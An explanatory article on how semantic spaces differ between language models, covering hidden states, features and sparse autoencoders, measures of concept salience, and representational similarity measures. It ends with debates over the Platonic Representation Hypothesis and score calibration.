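# How Semantic Spaces Differ Between Language Models, and Whether Models Emphasise Different Concepts as a Result

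## Semantic spaces and salience landscapes

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use those probabilities to pick the next piece, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Inside the model, words are lists of numbers, called vectors. Each vector can serve as the coordinates of a point, so together they form a space in which some words, sentences and concepts lie near one another and others far apart. A model's semantic space is this set of vectors together with its geometry, which is the distances, angles, neighbourhoods and directions among them.

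Two language models rarely have the same semantic space, even when they give similar answers. They can also emphasise different concepts when asked the same open question. It is not obvious whether these two differences are related.

### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the $O(N)$ Model* (2025) describes as roughly subwords. The model stores one fixed vector, the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token occurs. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses about 50,000 tokens and about 768 numbers for each, which is the scale of a small model. The lookup does not depend on context, so the word "bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

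Context enters in the layers. A layer is a stage of computation that adds something to the vector at every position in the text, and the vector that results is the hidden state of that token at that layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step, in slightly different symbols, as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + f_{\ell}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is the contribution of a part called attention, and $f_{\ell}$ that of a part called the feed-forward network. Attention draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, so "bank" can pick up something from "river"; the feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. One token in one sentence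 therefore passes through 32 successive hidden states, and anyone who compares two models has to say at which layer.

The prediction comes from the hidden state at the last position, after the last layer. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last position has access to all of it. The model also stores an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its output vector and the last hidden state (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

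$$\text{logit}_w = h \cdot u_w \qquad\qquad p(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}}$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the logit in this form, which omits the rescaling that most models apply to the hidden state just before this step. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). A small difference between two models at an early token can therefore change the rest of an answer.

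### Distance, direction and neighbourhood

Take a model whose hidden states have two numbers instead of 4,096, and suppose that only three tokens can come next: "meowed", with the output vector (−2, 0), "barked", with (2, 0), and "slept", with (0, 0). Four short texts give these results:

| Text so far | Last hidden state | "meowed" | "barked" | "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | (−1, −2) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
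| The kitten | (−1, 2) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| The dog | (1, −2) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| The puppy | (1, 2) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Distance here means straight-line distance. "The kitten" lies 2 away from "The puppy" and 4 away from "The cat", so its nearest neighbour is the other young animal, not the other feline. A point's neighbourhood is the list of points closest to it, and looking at that list is often the quickest way to see what a model represents as alike. A direction is the step from one point to another. The step from "The cat" to "The kitten" is (0, 4), and so is the step from "The dog" to "The puppy". Moving up in this model therefore means getting younger, and moving sideways means changing species. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when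 they are opposite.

If we rotate the whole plane by a quarter turn, including the output vectors, every hidden state in the table gets new coordinates, but all distances, angles and probabilities stay the same. Comparing a single coordinate between two models is therefore meaningless, so researchers compare spaces using scores based on distances, inner products or neighbourhoods.

A real model learns such an arrangement during training rather than having it programmed in. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* uses the word "presumably" even for the common picture of token embeddings, in which similar tokens lie in similar parts of the space.

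### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, as the upward direction corresponds to youth in the example. In a real model, the concept might be French text, sarcasm, or a particular city. The further a hidden state extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Treating each concept as a single direction is a working assumption that may be too simple. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for example, explores multidimensional representations of propositional facts.

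A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model can use far more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not quite at right angles. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, which is usually the case because most concepts are absent from most sentences. It is far easier with many dimensions, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically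 have a cosine of about 1/64, so they are close enough to perpendicular that the readings barely affect each other.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a hidden state $h$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i s_i d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant offset and the $s_i$ are strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths. Without the penalty the network could use every feature a little, and none would mean much. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name. The name is a human judgement, and the dictionary itself changes with its size and with the weight of the penalty, so a sparse autoencoder yields one inventory of a model's concepts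 among several possible ones.

### Four measures of salience

Salience has more than one meaning, even in research on human language. *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a stimulus attracts attention in a given setting, and notes that very predictable and very surprising elements can both be salient. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well language models follow a document, uses it to mean a concept's prominence in that document, on a scale from 0 to 5, and asks models which of two entities is more salient. A model can do well on that test and still favour some concepts over others. Salience as a property of the model is how readily it brings up, associates or gives weight to a concept, and there are at least four ways to quantify it.

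The simplest way to measure a concept's salience is to count how often a model mentions it unprompted. A researcher can give the model many open prompts ("Tell a story", "Name something worth worrying about") and record the share of answers that mention the concept. Psychologists use a similar method with people. In *Conceptualisations of landscape differ across European languages*, participants listed examples of "landscape", and the researchers examined the most cognitively salient ones. The answers included mountains, rivers, the sky and cows, and varied considerably between languages. The word "landscape" is itself a cue, and no prompt to a language model is wholly neutral either, so "unprompted" is a matter of degree.

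Strength of association makes the cue explicit. It compares the probability of a concept word $c$ after a cue $q$ with its probability after some neutral text $n$:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid q)}{p(c \mid n)}$$

The two measures can easily differ. The word "defenestration" would probably almost never appear in answers to open prompts, but become very likely after a sentence about Prague in 1618. Advice to see a professional could show the reverse pattern, appearing in many answers without being strongly tied to any one cue.

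A third measure uses the hidden states rather than the output. It is the share of their total variance, across many texts, that lies along the concept's direction. In the two-number model, the variance is 4 along youth and 1 along species, so youth accounts for 80% and species for 20%. These shares depend on the sample of texts as well as the model. If the kittens and puppies were removed, the share for youth would drop to zero. When features are in superposition, their directions overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

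The fourth measure is causal and records how much the output changes when researchers alter the concept in the hidden state. Doing this by adding a direction to the hidden states is called steering. Moving "The kitten" from (−1, 2) to (−1, −2) changes it from young to adult, but every probability in the table stays the same. Moving it to (1, 2) instead changes its species and swaps the probabilities of "meowed" and "barked". Species therefore determines which of the two sounds is more likely, though it accounts for only one fifth of the variance, and youth, which accounts for the other four fifths, has no effect on the next token.

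Real models offer similar cases. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* describes a design in which the model adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. Part of the variance in its hidden states therefore reflects where a token appears, although the model's ordinary answers don't mention this. A claim that a concept is more salient in one model than in another means little unless it specifies how salience is measured.

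### Where the phrase "salience landscape" comes from

A model's salience landscape is the set of its salience scores for many concepts. The term comes from writing about the human mind, where at least two authors have used it in different senses, and it is not standard in machine learning.

*Broken Mirrors* (Ramachandran and Oberman, 2006) used the idea of a salience landscape in a theory of autism that their group had developed with William Hirstein and Portia Iversen. They proposed that the amygdala, a brain structure that helps set emotional responses, gradually builds a map of the emotional significance of everything in a person's surroundings. They suggested that altered connections may distort this map in children with autism, so that trivial things set off extreme reactions. They found some support for this in skin-conductance measurements on 37 children, and presented it as a conjecture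 that needed further testing.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke uses the phrase more broadly. In his lectures, as Lesser summarises them in *19 • Here- and Now-ness*, he explains that consciousness picks a few features out of everything a person could notice, brings some of them to the foreground and keeps changing the selection. This depends on a process that Vervaeke, in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, calls relevance realization, by which a system finds the information it needs and ignores most of the rest without checking it. He argues that this process cannot take place at the level of mental representation, because representing an object already requires selecting a few of its countless properties.

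Little of this applies to language models beyond the image of a map with high and low places. None of the four measures corresponds to emotional arousal. If Vervaeke is right, a record of how strongly a model represents each concept also can't explain why some things are relevant and others are not, because it captures too late a stage in the process. "Salience landscape" is still acceptable shorthand for a distribution of scores on a stated measure.

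### Two questions about difference

The semantic spaces of different models may differ because of initial weights, size, training data, architecture or fine-tuning. Researchers can vary some of these factors one at a time, at least in small models. A further question is whether differences between the spaces lead models to emphasise different concepts.

The second question is harder because it combines two claims. One is that two models behave differently, emphasising different concepts. Researchers can test this on the first measure by giving both models the same prompts many times and checking whether the difference between the models is larger than the variation between runs of one model. The other claim is that differences in the models' geometry cause the difference in emphasis. Models could differ in emphasis even if this causal claim were false.

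In the two-number model, geometry and emphasis can change independently. Shrinking the youth coordinate to a quarter of its size puts "The kitten" at (−1, 0.5) and "The cat" at (−1, −0.5). The nearest neighbour of "The kitten" then changes from "The puppy" to "The cat", but all the probabilities stay the same. If the four hidden states instead keep their original positions and only the output vector of "slept" moves, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), sleep becomes much more salient for young animals: the probability of "slept" rises from 11.7% to 49.5% after "The kitten" and falls to 1.8% after "The cat". Emphasis can even shift with no change to the model, if an operator puts an instruction before the user's text or changes the rule for picking tokens from the probabilities.

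If output vectors count as part of the semantic space because they also represent words, the claim that differences in the space cause differences in emphasis is nearly empty, since every next-token probability comes from inner products between vectors in the space. The claim has content only if researchers measure the geometry separately from the output, for instance through distances between hidden states, and find that the concepts whose surroundings differ most between two models are also those whose emphasis differs most.

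That would still be a correlation, and a common cause could produce it. A model with more legal text in its training data might draw finer distinctions among legal concepts and also mention them more often, without one causing the other. To test whether geometry affects emphasis, a researcher has to change one model's geometry while holding the rest of the model fixed, and see whether its emphasis moves towards the other model's.

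## How the spaces of two models are compared

### Matching rows, unmatched columns

To compare two semantic spaces, a researcher feeds the same $N$ inputs to both models and records one vector for each input. This gives two tables of numbers, $R$ for model A and $R'$ for model B, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. Row 7 comes from the same input in both tables, but the columns don't correspond. One table may have 768 columns and the other 4,096, and even when the widths are equal, column 12 of one table has no particular relation to column 12 of the other, because training starts from random weights and can put a concept along almost any combination of axes.

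A researcher comparing two spaces has to decide which changes the measure should ignore, so that spaces differing only by those changes count as the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates. Reordering the columns, rotating the space or reflecting it keeps all distances and angles. Adding the same vector to every row keeps the distances but not the angles, and multiplying everything by one number keeps the angles but not the distances. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, so in general it keeps neither.

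The survey defines 53 measures, but knowing five of them, or close variants, is enough to follow most work on language models. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap compare the relations among the rows, so the two models can have different widths. Procrustes and linear prediction fit a map from one space to the other.

### Comparing relations among the inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and compares distances. The researcher measures the distance between every two inputs in model A, does the same in model B, and correlates the two lists:

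$$\text{RSA}(A,B) = \rho\,(d^A, d^B)$$

Here $d^A$ is the list of $N(N-1)/2$ distances in model A, and $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks. Take four words and two models:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank | Distance in B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| car–bus | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.80 | 3 | 0.95 | 6 |
| cat–car | 0.85 | 4 | 0.90 | 5 |
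| dog–bus | 0.90 | 5 | 0.85 | 4 |
| cat–bus | 0.95 | 6 | 0.80 | 3 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 22, and for six pairs the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 22 / (6 \cdot 35)$, or about 0.37. That is a low score for two models that both put the animals together, the vehicles together and the two groups far apart. The models disagree mostly about the order of the four long distances, and ranking treats the large gap between 0.20 and 0.80 the same as the small one between 0.80 and 0.85. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the same distances is 0.95. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which correlation they used.

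Rank-based RSA with straight-line distances is unaffected by rotation, shifts and overall scaling. With cosine distance (one minus the cosine), it is still unaffected by rotation and scaling, but shifts can change the result. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses correlation distance, which subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates from each of them before taking the cosine. That average depends on the axes, so strictly speaking, rotation can change the result too.

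RSA can miss disagreement among close neighbours, because most of the pairs it compares are not close. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, of which at most a thousand join an input to its nearest neighbour. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five classes. When they shuffled the points within each class but kept the class centres in place, RSA was still 0.93, although a variant restricted to nearest neighbours fell to −0.16. RSA was only 0.14 when they rearranged the centres and left each class intact.

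Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought to the comparison of neural networks, uses inner products. The researcher subtracts the average row from every row, computes the inner product of every two rows, and collects the results in an $N \times N$ matrix $\bar K$ for each model. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as two long vectors:

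$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K^A_{ij}\, \bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when a space is rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled. If the distances in the example are cosine distances between vectors of length 1, CKA is 0.99, because the split between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variation in both matrices.

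That dominance is also CKA's weakness, because a direction with little variance hardly affects the score, whatever the model uses it for. Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which Ding and colleagues removed components from a model's hidden states. CKA still indicated high similarity to the original after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. CKA can also be low when two sets of vectors are almost identical. Davari and colleagues, also covered in the survey, started with two identical sets and brought CKA down to almost zero by moving a single vector in one of them far away.

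Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap drops distances altogether. For each input $i$, the researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $\mathcal N_A(i)$ and $\mathcal N_B(i)$, and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal N_A(i) \cap \mathcal N_B(i)|}{k}$$

In the example, "dog" and "cat" are each other's nearest neighbour in both models, and so are "car" and "bus". The overlap at $k=1$ is therefore 1.0, while the rank correlation is 0.37. At $k=2$ the overlap drops to 0.5, because the second neighbour of "dog" is "car" in model A and "bus" in model B, and the other three words also share only one of their two neighbours. At $k=3$ it is 1.0 again, because every list then contains all the other words. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that, in general, the score approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole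 set. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated spaces have an average overlap of $k/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of words.

Overlap stays the same under any change that preserves the neighbour lists, even one that bends the space. It doesn't depend on the order of neighbours within the lists or, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out, on the distances to them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) adopted overlap because CKA seemed too strict for its purpose. Some researchers divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists instead of by $k$. Five shared neighbours out of ten then score 0.33 instead of 0.5, so overlap figures from different papers may not be comparable.

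### Fitting one space onto the other

Orthogonal Procrustes asks how closely one space fits the other after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(R,R') = \min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^2 + \lVert R'\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert R^{\top}R'\rVert_*}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ for the sum of the singular values, which are the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. A result of zero means a perfect fit. Researchers usually center both tables and scale them to the same overall size first, so that shifts and scaling don't count either. The tables also need equal widths, so researchers usually add columns of zeros to the narrower one or compress the wider one.

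Unlike the relational measures, Procrustes yields a map as well as a score. After applying $Q$, a researcher can take the cosine between each word's vectors in the two models to see which words fit badly. Klabunde and colleagues mention the method's use in studying how words change over time. It suits questions about particular concepts, which a researcher cannot answer from a single score for the whole space.

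Linear prediction allows any linear map $W$, including one that stretches and squashes. For centered tables, the score is the share of the variance in $R'$ that the best map from $R$ accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert R' - RW \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R' \rVert_F^2}$$

The score depends on the direction of prediction. A model that represents ten concepts may perfectly predict a model that represents only five of them, while prediction in the other direction fails. The score stays the same under any invertible linear map of the predicting space, but only under rotation, shifts and overall scaling of the predicted space. If the predicting space has at least as many independent columns as there are inputs, a linear map can fit any predicted space exactly, so the fit in the dog–cat–car–bus example would be exact whatever the predicted space contained. Wu and Khosla avoid this by fitting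 the map on some inputs and scoring it on others.

Comparing the two-number model from the previous section with two altered copies shows how much the results of the five measures can differ. The model has four texts at (±1, ±2), with species on the first axis and youth on the second. One copy has its youth coordinate shrunk to a quarter of its value, and the other has its species coordinate set to zero.

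| Measure | Dog–cat–car–bus, A and B | Original and copy with youth shrunk | Original and copy without species |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ranks) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Overlap at $k=1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best, centered and scaled) | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Linear prediction (of the original, in the last two columns) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

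Shrinking the youth coordinate, as before, leaves every next-word probability the same. The copy without the species coordinate doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, and it gives "meowed", "barked" and "slept" a probability of one third each after every text. Yet RSA, CKA, overlap and Procrustes all rate this copy as closer to the original than the copy with youth shrunk, because they respond to the large youth coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. Linear prediction ranks the copies correctly, but its score of 0.80 for the copy without species gives little indication that the missing fifth contains everything relevant to the output.

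Klabunde and colleagues set out both sides of the debate over whether a measure should ignore stretching. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next linear layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that stretching affects how a network trains, and that a measure that ignores it would treat nearly all spaces as equivalent when there are more columns than inputs. Scoring on fresh inputs answers only the second objection. Raghu's argument seems stronger when the question is what a finished model can do with its hidden states, while Kornblith's matters more for how training produced them.

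Researchers can't check these measures against an independent record of the true similarity, so they test them on cases where they think they know the answer. In one such test, they train the same network from two sets of initial weights and check whether each layer is more similar to its counterpart than to any other layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that CKA passes this test, while several measures based on canonical correlation, another way of allowing for linear maps, fail it. Across the wider range of tests that Klabunde and colleagues collected, no measure is consistently best.

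### Choices that move a score

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare. Comparing every pair gives the most complete results, but many studies report only the pair with the highest score. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest of many scores tends to be high by chance alone. Choosing the layer in advance avoids this problem. Wu and Khosla use the penultimate layer for their main comparisons, although that layer may not have the same function in a shallow model as in a deep one.

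A model produces a hidden state for every token in a sentence, but most measures need one vector per sentence. One option is to use the last token's hidden state, since it is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. But the model also uses that state to predict what comes next, so it may reflect the expected continuation as much as the meaning. Wu and Khosla instead average the hidden states of all tokens except special markers and padding. Averaging reduces the influence of each token, which weakens distinctions that depend on a single word, such as "not".

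Different tokenizers make it hard to compare models token by token. One might cut "defenestration" into three pieces and another into five, so the pieces can't be matched one to one. Researchers can average the token vectors in each word or sentence, or use the last token of each word, which has access to all of the word's pieces. They can also compare only words that both tokenizers leave whole, but this favours common words, on which the models may agree more than on other words.

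Similarity scores depend on the inputs as well as the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a set of hidden states as a joint product of a model and the data fed to it. If half the inputs are recipes and half are court rulings, almost any two models will separate the halves, so RSA and CKA will be high. Cui and colleagues, in a study described by Klabunde and colleagues, found that two networks with random weights could score as more similar than two networks trained for the same task, because similarities among the inputs carried over into the early layers. CKA can also be high when two models rely on different features that occur together, such as hair and eyes in photographs of faces. Distinguishing these models requires inputs in which one feature varies without the other.

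The number of inputs also affects overlap. A sentence's ten nearest neighbours may share little more than a topic with it in a set of a thousand sentences, but may be near-paraphrases of it in a set of a million. With $k$ fixed, overlap therefore measures agreement on finer distinctions as the set grows.

Cosines can also hide differences between a language model's hidden states, which often have a few coordinates that are very large in nearly every text. These coordinates make all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose two texts have the hidden states (50, 1) and (50, −1). Their cosine is 0.999, even though they are opposite on the only coordinate where they differ. The usual remedy is mean-centering, which subtracts the sample's average vector from every vector. If that average is (50, 0), the states become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine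 of −1. CKA includes this step, and straight-line distances are the same with or without it, but RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap need it when they use cosines.

Mean-centering does not help when a coordinate is large and also varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel, whom Klabunde and colleagues cite, also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and the cosines between words then agreed better with human judgements of similarity. But this division gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that carry mostly noise, and makes the result depend on the axes. It would also erase the difference between the original two-number model and the copy with youth shrunk, so all five measures would show a perfect match.

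### Testing whether a match is usable

A high score means that two spaces look alike under some measure. Model stitching tests whether one model can work with the other's hidden states. The researcher runs an input through the first $l$ layers of model A, converts the hidden states with a small added layer $g$, and feeds the result into the layers of model B after layer $m$:

$$\tilde f = f^{B}_{>m} \circ g \circ f^{A}_{\le l}$$

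Training changes only $g$ and leaves both original models fixed. The training targets are usually the correct answers or model B's outputs. The score is the stitched model's performance minus model B's, so a value near zero means that no important information was lost in the mapping. Computing $g$ directly, as the linear map that best predicts model B's hidden states, takes less compute, but it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, whether or not model B uses them.

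Suppose we stitch an altered copy of the two-number model (model A) to the original (model B). For the copy with youth shrunk, $g$ only has to multiply the second coordinate by four. For the copy without species, no $g$ can succeed despite a CKA of 0.97, because "The cat" and "The dog" have become the same point.

Success is harder to interpret. If $g$ is a large network, it may do processing that model A did not, so researchers keep it simple. Bansal and colleagues, for example, used a linear map applied to each token separately when they stitched transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Even then, a good result means only that model A contains the information model B needs in a form that $g$ can convert. Model A may not use that information itself. Klabunde and colleagues caution that the result can also vary between training runs of $g$ and with the layers chosen.

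Transferring steering directions between models tests one concept at a time. Suppose adding a direction $v$ to the hidden states of model A makes its answers more formal. The researcher uses ordinary texts to fit a map from A's hidden states to B's, $h_B \approx h_A W + b$, and converts the direction to $vW$. The offset $b$ drops out because a direction is a difference between two points. The researcher then adds $vW$ to the hidden states of model B and checks whether its answers also become more formal. As a control, the researcher adds a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model's output.

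In the two-number model, the direction from cat to dog is (2, 0), and the map to the copy with youth shrunk leaves it unchanged. In that copy, "The kitten" is at (−1, 0.5). Adding the direction moves it to (1, 0.5), which swaps the probabilities of "meowed" and "barked", as it does in the original. The map to the copy without species turns the same direction into (0, 0), so adding it there changes nothing.

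In real models, a transfer can fail because the map is poor for that concept, the push is too weak, or model B does not represent the concept as a single direction at that layer. The researcher can narrow down the cause by deriving a direction for the same concept from model B's own hidden states. If that direction steers model B at the same layer and strength at which the one carried over from model A fails, the map is most likely the problem.

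## How far language models agree

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same dog. If a vision model and a language model both learn to represent the things their data describes, they should place those things at similar distances from one another. The idea prompted lively debate and much follow-up work (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

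The researchers gave three reasons to expect convergence. First, a representation that serves many tasks has to contain more information about the world than one that serves a single task, so fewer representations qualify. Second, a larger network can get closer to the best available solution, while smaller networks end up with different approximations of it. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which narrows the choice among solutions that perform equally well. The researchers also accepted that images and text may capture different information, which would limit how similar image and language models can become.

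These arguments mostly concern what information a model represents. Models can still arrange that information differently, because a later layer can undo a stretching of the space. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that more data doesn't always remove these differences. They trained a small linear network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, starting from different random weights. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs passed their tests of agreement on distances, neighbours or CKA, regardless of the amount of training data. With a penalty on large weights, the runs did agree once they had enough data. The experiment is a counterexample to the general claim that enough data must produce a single geometry, although a linear network is much simpler than a language model and several of the study's predictions failed on more realistic networks.

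Later researchers have most closely examined evidence from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. The original researchers computed the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The score was higher for more capable language models.

### Scores that rise with size alone

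More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues found that both properties raise similarity scores even between unrelated spaces.

The effect of width is easiest to see with random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, a small set of random vectors will be nearly perpendicular to one another. Each vector then has a large inner product with itself and small ones with the rest, so the matrices of inner products from two unrelated models look alike. CKA compares exactly those matrices. Shi and colleagues give its expected value when the inputs of model B are randomly shuffled against those of model A:

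$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{N-1}$$

$N$ is the number of inputs, and $P$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions over which a model's variance spreads. For pure noise with $d$ coordinates, $P$ is about $Nd/(N+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models of width 768 would have a CKA of about 0.43, and two of width 4,096 would reach 0.80. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance CKA is lower. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only about 1% here, whatever the width.

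When researchers measure the similarity of two models by their best-matching pair of layers alone, deeper models tend to score higher by chance because they have more pairs to compare. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Their remedy is a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong partner, recompute the score, and repeat this many times (200 in their simulations). The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the threshold $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

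$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a raw overlap of 0.12 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.10. If the raw score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, that maximum has to be recomputed for each shuffle, with the same shuffle in every layer.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours,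 but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the original hypothesis, since two spaces with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

Shi and colleagues dispute the part about global scores. The best match between two models may occur in one layer, while the highest chance score comes from another layer that spreads its variance over more directions. Calibrating the maximum then subtracts the noise of one layer from the signal of another. They measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models:

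| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It left the trend almost unchanged in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend did not change direction in any of the four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. That seems right, although LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a reliable trend.

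The trend in neighbour overlap is not reliable either. The original study clipped extreme values before comparing vectors. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trend in BLOOMZ at mid depth changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. This reversal may be due to a few very large coordinates, which are common in language models. All four families also date from 2023 or earlier, so these results don't show whether today's largest models are still converging.

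### Neighbours, distances and the size of the test

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that Gröger and colleagues therefore could not tell which of these two differences mattered. They lacked a global measure that ignores distances, so the study uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs.

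In the dog–cat–car–bus example, model A's tree has the links dog–cat, car–bus and dog–car. Model B's tree has car–bus, dog–cat and cat–bus. The trees share two of their three links, so the tree overlap is 0.67.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models had a tree overlap above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how closely its two lengths agreed:

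$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $\tau$ is a tolerance (not the threshold used in calibration). At a tolerance of 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39. With this tolerance, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At a tolerance of 0.01, both fell to less than 6%. Some loss was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score, but the scores also rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance shrank. This suggests that models converge on which inputs belong together much more than on the distances between them.

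Overlap between spanning trees is mostly evidence about nearest neighbours, so it is doubtful whether it reveals anything about global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In the four-word example, both shared links join a word to its nearest neighbour, and the trees differ in the only link that joins animals to vehicles. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in 136 pairs of vision and language models, where about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but the study did not establish a trend with size.

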